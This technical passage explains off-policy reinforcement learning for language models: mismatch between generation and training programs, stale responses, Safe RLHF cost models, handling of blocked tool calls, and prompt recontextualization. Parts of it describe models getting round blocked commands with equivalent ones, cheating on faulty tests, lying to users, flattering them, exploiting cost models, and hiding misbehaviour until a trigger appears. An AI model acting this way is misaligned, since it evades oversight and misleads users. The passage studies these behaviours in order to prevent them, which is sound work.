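Chen and colleagues learn $\mu$ from stored data. In their experiments they set $\epsilon$ to 0, so that testing should cost no more per episode than running the target policy. In two grid worlds, their method's cost per episode was 0.85 to 0.86 times that of on-policy testing. Another method, without the constraint, was slightly more precise per episode, but its cost was about 1.6 times that of on-policy testing. On five simulated robots, their method matched the precision of 1,000 on-policy episodes with a total cost 25% to 57.5% lower.

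The constraint is relative to the target policy, so if that policy is dangerous, the test may be equally dangerous. The learned behaviour policy can also be wrong if there are few stored data, in which case Chen and colleagues recommend ordinary on-policy testing. *SaVeR* (2024) instead keeps the return during data collection close to that of a trusted baseline policy, which is more suitable when nobody trusts the new policy yet.

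These savings apply to estimates of reward. Estimating the cost itself conflicts with keeping it low, because the most informative data come from costly actions. If some actions always incur a cost of 1 and others never do, the lowest-variance choice in a one-step problem is to take only the costly ones. That is acceptable in a simulator, but *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) warns that a behaviour policy tuned there can still give noisy estimates in the real environment. The paper instead tunes the policy against a worst-case model of the environment.

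## Fresh and stored responses in language-model training

When a language model writes a response, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. A rollout is a complete response. If the model can use tools such as a web search or a command line, some of its tokens form tool calls, and a rollout is a whole task attempt, including the tools' replies. Importance ratios multiply at every step of a rollout, and a model may take thousands of steps to answer one question.

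### How a training run collects responses

Developers often train language models with PPO or with a close relative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, give the advantage of response $i$ as

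$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

with a small constant added to the denominator. If two of eight responses to a maths problem are correct and score 1, and the others score 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, and the update clips each token's importance ratio as PPO does.

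Most people regard GRPO as on-policy because it usually discards each batch after a few updates. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) question that label in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, where they derive this family of methods without assuming that the data come from any particular policy. In practice, the data rarely come from exactly the policy being trained, even before the first update.

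### When two programs disagree about a token

Most systems generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that the generation program gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave a probability of 0. In the terms used so far, the generation program computes the behaviour policy and the training program computes the target policy.

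Most of the differences are tiny, but they can add up. Suppose the training program gives each token a log-probability that is 0.002 higher on average. The ratio is then about 1.002 for one token, but over 1,000 tokens the gaps add up to 2, so the ratio for the whole response is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the log-probabilities were lower by the same amount, the ratio would be about 0.14. If the gaps were independent with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.002, they would mostly cancel, and the ratio would usually stay within about 13% of 1.

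*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the damage done when the generation program and the training program compute different probabilities for the same text. It compares ordinary generation software with VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's exactly. It reports training a model with 30 billion parameters on maths problems, with one update per batch. With the ordinary software, the reward on test problems peaked at 0.293 around step 280 and then fell to 0.067. With VeXact, it reached 0.534.

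The usual check that PPO's ratio starts at 1 doesn't always reveal this problem, because many language-model systems recompute the "old" probabilities with the training program. The ratio then starts at exactly 1 even though another program chose the tokens. In a GRPO run of this kind, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, while the usual measures of distance between the old and new policies stayed almost flat. To detect the mismatch, an engineer has to store the generation program's probabilities and compare them with the recomputed ones.

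The documentation for the training library verl distinguishes three policies: the one that generated the response, the one that anchors PPO's clipping, and the one being trained.

### Truncated weights and rejected responses

One correction is to multiply each token's update by its probability under the training program divided by its probability under the generation program, but this gives a few tokens very large weights. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured these ratios on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A small rounding difference between the two programs can send a token through different subnetworks. In their data, the bound on the update's error was more than twenty times as large with the exact weights as without weights.

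*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposes truncated importance sampling, which replaces the ratio $k$ with $\min(k, C)$. With a cap of 2, a token with a ratio of 5 gets 40% of its correct weight. This adds some bias but prevents a single token from dominating the update. Yu and colleagues make the cap depend on the token's probability $p$ under the training program:

$$\min\{\,k,\; 1 + \lambda\,(1-p)\,\}.$$

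Here $\lambda$ is a fixed threshold, not a multiplier on cost. With $\lambda = 1$, the cap is 1.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. At 0.99, even a small excess indicates a large disagreement. This version had the best average over five maths benchmarks on all three models tested.

Capping each token's ratio does not affect the response with a ratio of 7.4, since each of its tokens has a ratio near 1.002. Weighting single tokens also does not correct for how often the current model would reach each state, meaning the text before each token. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects a whole response when its tokens' probabilities have moved too far on average. The paper bounds the remaining error by $A_{\max} T^2 \bar\kappa$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, $T$ the number of tokens and $\bar\kappa$ the average KL divergence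 per token. For 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.001, the bound is 1,000 times the largest advantage. Like CPO's bound, it shows which factors contribute to the error but cannot guarantee that the error in a given run is small.

The experiments are more encouraging. In *FlashREINFORCE*, a version that masked single tokens collapsed near update 1,200. Without any rejection, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, while the full method kept improving. In the VeXact experiments, truncated weights combined with whole-response rejection nearly matched training without any mismatch. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncation and masking sometimes only postpone a collapse, so a short stable run is weak evidence that a correction works.

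### How old a response can be

When a training run waits for every response to finish, the longest ones hold it up. Asynchronous systems keep generating responses while the model trains, so some of the responses it learns from come from older weights. *AREAL* (Fu et al., 2025) reports training up to 2.77 times as fast this way, with equal or better final results.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separate the effect of old weights from that of rounding in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on number puzzles for 40 steps, generating responses either at low precision or with the initial weights throughout. The table shows test accuracy, which rose from 8.2% to 46.5% with on-policy training.

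| Correction | Low-precision generation | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring addresses the baseline problem in the doorway example, where an error in the baseline could push the policy either way. It subtracts from each direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ the average direction under the behaviour policy. This average is zero for on-policy data. Since the filter always recorded "slow", the subtraction would have reduced the faulty update to zero.

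Centring was enough for rounding errors, which stay about the same size during training. But when the generator uses old weights, each biased update moves the model further from the generator, which makes the next update more biased. The paper's own method refreshes the generator's weights when the effective sample size of the importance weights falls below half the number of tokens.

The number of updates since a response was generated is only a rough measure of its age. Song and colleagues found that the largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. If a run is just stable at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with a refresh every 4 updates, refreshing every 16 updates would require lowering the rate to about $1 \times 10^{-6}$. In runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the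 collapse, so an engineer can think a lower rate has prevented a collapse that it has only delayed.

This helps explain why published limits differ so much. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng et al., 2025) matches on-policy results with data at least 256 updates old, using a method that limits the spread of the importance weights. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that even allowing responses up to 8 updates old slowed early learning. *RLAX* (2025) raised its limit from 16 to 32 versions and cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds. This did not slow learning per step in its main run, but high staleness did slow learning in tests with a smaller model. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) attributes collapse to further reducing the probability of tokens that have a negative advantage and are already much less likely under the current model than under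 the old one. Much of the other stale data was still useful.

A response can age while the model writes it or while it waits in a queue. Suppose version 10 writes the first half of a response, version 12 writes the second half, and the trainer uses it at version 15. Its average age is 4 versions, 1 from the writing and 3 from the wait. Li, Ling and colleagues' method, PACE, discards surplus responses when the queue grows, but is less ready to discard long ones to which the newer model still assigns a high probability. It matched the performance of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

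Discarding responses by age alone would remove too many long ones. In *DORA* (2026), responses one version old passed 55.6% of the time and fresh ones 58.9%, but controlling for problem difficulty eliminated the gap. The older responses were longer because more of them were for hard problems, which take longer to solve.

A similar bias could affect a safety limit. Suppose 10% of an agent's task attempts are long and cause harm 20% of the time, while the rest cause harm 2% of the time. The true harm rate is 3.8%. If an age limit removes half the long attempts, the measured rate falls to 2.9%, and a Lagrange multiplier set from the remaining data will be too low. The remedy is to measure cost on every finished attempt from the latest model before discarding any for training.

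### A cost model and a multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (2023) brought the constrained objective from robotics to language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer. *Safe RLHF* adds a cost model that learns from separate judgements of harm. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes its loss, for a more harmful response $y_1$ and a safer one $y_2$, the cost model $C$ minimises

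$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is 1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term ranks the two responses, and the others put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

PPO then maximises reward while a multiplier holds the average cost below a limit. Because safe responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones in the average. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

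*Safe RLHF* updates the multiplier from a moving average of the cost model's scores, so old data affects the update even when every response is fresh. Suppose the moving average is 1 and each update gives 90% of the weight to its previous value. If the language model's average cost suddenly drops to −1 and the limit is zero, the multiplier keeps rising for six more batches.

A larger difference from robotics is that a robot's sensors record the cost of a collision, whereas here a learned model supplies the cost. Fresh responses give an unbiased estimate of the average score the cost model assigns to the current policy's responses, but not of the actual harm. Training can also push the policy toward responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, much as off-policy training of a robot can exploit a critic that underestimates cost. People therefore have to judge a sample of the newest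 responses. The evidence for margins based on disagreement between critics and for PID multipliers comes mostly from simulated robots, and it is not known whether either would help with a language model's cost model.

Later work has changed the constraint, the multiplier or the training method. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original scheme to models that also process images. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier, but tests this on a model with only 70 million parameters.

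### Penalties and blocked tool calls

A penalty in the reward leaves the data on-policy, because the model still generated every token. With GRPO, however, the size of the penalty may not matter. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt solve the task and score 1, but one of them also leaks a password. With a penalty of 1, that response has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have 0.38. With a penalty of 10, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also ten times larger. If all eight responses leak the password, the penalty cancels out.

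Raising a multiplier inside a GRPO reward therefore has no effect on groups whose responses differ only in cost, though it does when the task scores also differ. To avoid this, an engineer can leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, as one variant of GRPO does, or compute separate advantages for reward and cost, as *Safe RLHF* does with PPO.

A block on a tool call works like a safety filter on a robot. Suppose the model issues a command to delete a folder, and the software blocks it and returns an error message. If the training record keeps the command as the model wrote it, the block is part of the environment and the update is valid. The error message is part of the state, so the training code must leave its tokens out of the update. If the software substitutes a harmless command and records it as the model's own, the data become off-policy.

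Without a penalty, the model may keep making a blocked request or learn to reach the same result with a command the block does not recognise. Krasowski and colleagues' finding that a penalty reduced interventions is a reasonable starting point for tool calls, but it comes from two simple control tasks, and a shell command has far more near-equivalents than a turn rate. The filter-off test also applies to tool calls, as long as it takes place in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it.

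### Rewritten responses

A person or another model may also rewrite an unsafe response before the user sees it. If the training code then treats the rewrite as the model's own response, it makes the same error as recording "slow" when the policy proposed "fast". In that case, a poor score for the rewrite makes the model less likely to produce the safe text.

Importance weights cannot fix the update. Suppose the editor inserts 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the editor's habits and 0.05 under the model. The ratio for the whole response is then $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$, so a correctly weighted update would give the rewrite almost no weight. If the editor is a person, nobody knows the editor's probabilities. If the code recomputed the old probabilities with the training program, the ratio would again be 1, which would hide the problem.

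Supervised training avoids the problem by changing the goal. It raises the log-probability of the rewritten text without assuming that the model wrote it, so it needs no ratio. In Li, Zhou and Lan's analysis, the unwanted drift in off-policy updates pulls the model towards the behaviour policy when the advantage is positive and pushes it away when the advantage is negative. Supervised training uses the same pull deliberately and never pushes the model away. Its weakness is that the model learns to continue the editor's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own.

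Preference training uses both texts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the rewrite $y^+$ and the original draft $y^-$ and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts. These ratios measure how far the model has moved and do not reweight any data, so it does not matter who wrote the texts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.31 once the log-probability of the rewrite has risen by 5 and that of the draft has fallen by 5. The loss would fall just as far if the rewrite stayed where it was and the draft fell by 10, so the model may learn to avoid the draft without learning to write the rewrite.

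*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adds a cost limit to training on fixed preference pairs, partly to avoid the memory that *Safe RLHF* needs for three trained models. As with any offline method, measuring how often the finished model still writes unsafe responses requires sampling new ones and checking them.

### Changing the prompt between generation and training

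Developers can also keep a response but change the prompt it is paired with in training. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues introduced recontextualization in 2025 for cases where the reward mistakenly favours bad behaviour, such as code that passes a faulty test by cheating. They generate responses under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, then train on them as though they came from a prompt that permitted it. They report that this made models less likely to cheat on faulty tests, lie to users or flatter them.

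The method is off-policy by design. The behaviour policy is the model under the discouraging prompt, and the target policy is the same model under the permissive prompt. If the log-probability of a response's tokens is on average 0.01 lower under the permissive prompt, a 500-token response has an importance ratio of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007.

Here the usual correction would defeat the purpose. Suppose the model cheats 5% of the time under the discouraging prompt and 40% under the permissive one, and the faulty reward is 1 for cheating and 0.8 for honest work. If we treat cheating as a single choice, as at the doorway, ordinary training under the permissive prompt gives an average update of

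$$0.4 \times 0.6 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = +0.048 ,$$

which makes cheating more likely. Recontextualised data give

$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times 1 - 0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = -0.274 ,$$

which makes it less likely. Exact importance weights would turn the second result back into the first.

The update also depends on the baseline. Subtracting the average reward of 0.81 changes the recontextualised update to +0.0095, which still encourages cheating, but only a fifth as strongly as ordinary training does. GRPO subtracts such an average and then divides by the standard deviation, which narrows the difference further. Supervised training on the same responses, without any reward, would pull the cheating rate under the permissive prompt towards 5%. The benefit in this simple model therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a real model could behave differently because it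 makes thousands of connected choices.

Inoculation prompting keeps the data on-policy by using the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them. The prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour during training, in the hope that the model will not show it when the request is absent. A drawback is that the prompt can change what the model explores. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that such a prompt led models trained with GRPO for 2,000 steps to try giving risky advice earlier in training. The timing varied by several hundred steps between seeds, and some runs never began to misbehave, so a comparison based on one or two seeds would be unreliable.

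*Conditional misalignment* (2026) compares fresh and borrowed data by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 under an inoculation prompt, once on its own responses and once on responses from Qwen3-32B. More broadly, the paper warns that common remedies can leave misbehaviour hidden until a particular context triggers it. A developer who changes the prompt during training should therefore measure misbehaviour under the generation prompt, the training prompt, no special prompt and the prompts that users will write. A robot can similarly be tested with its filter on and off, but there are too many possible prompts to test them all.
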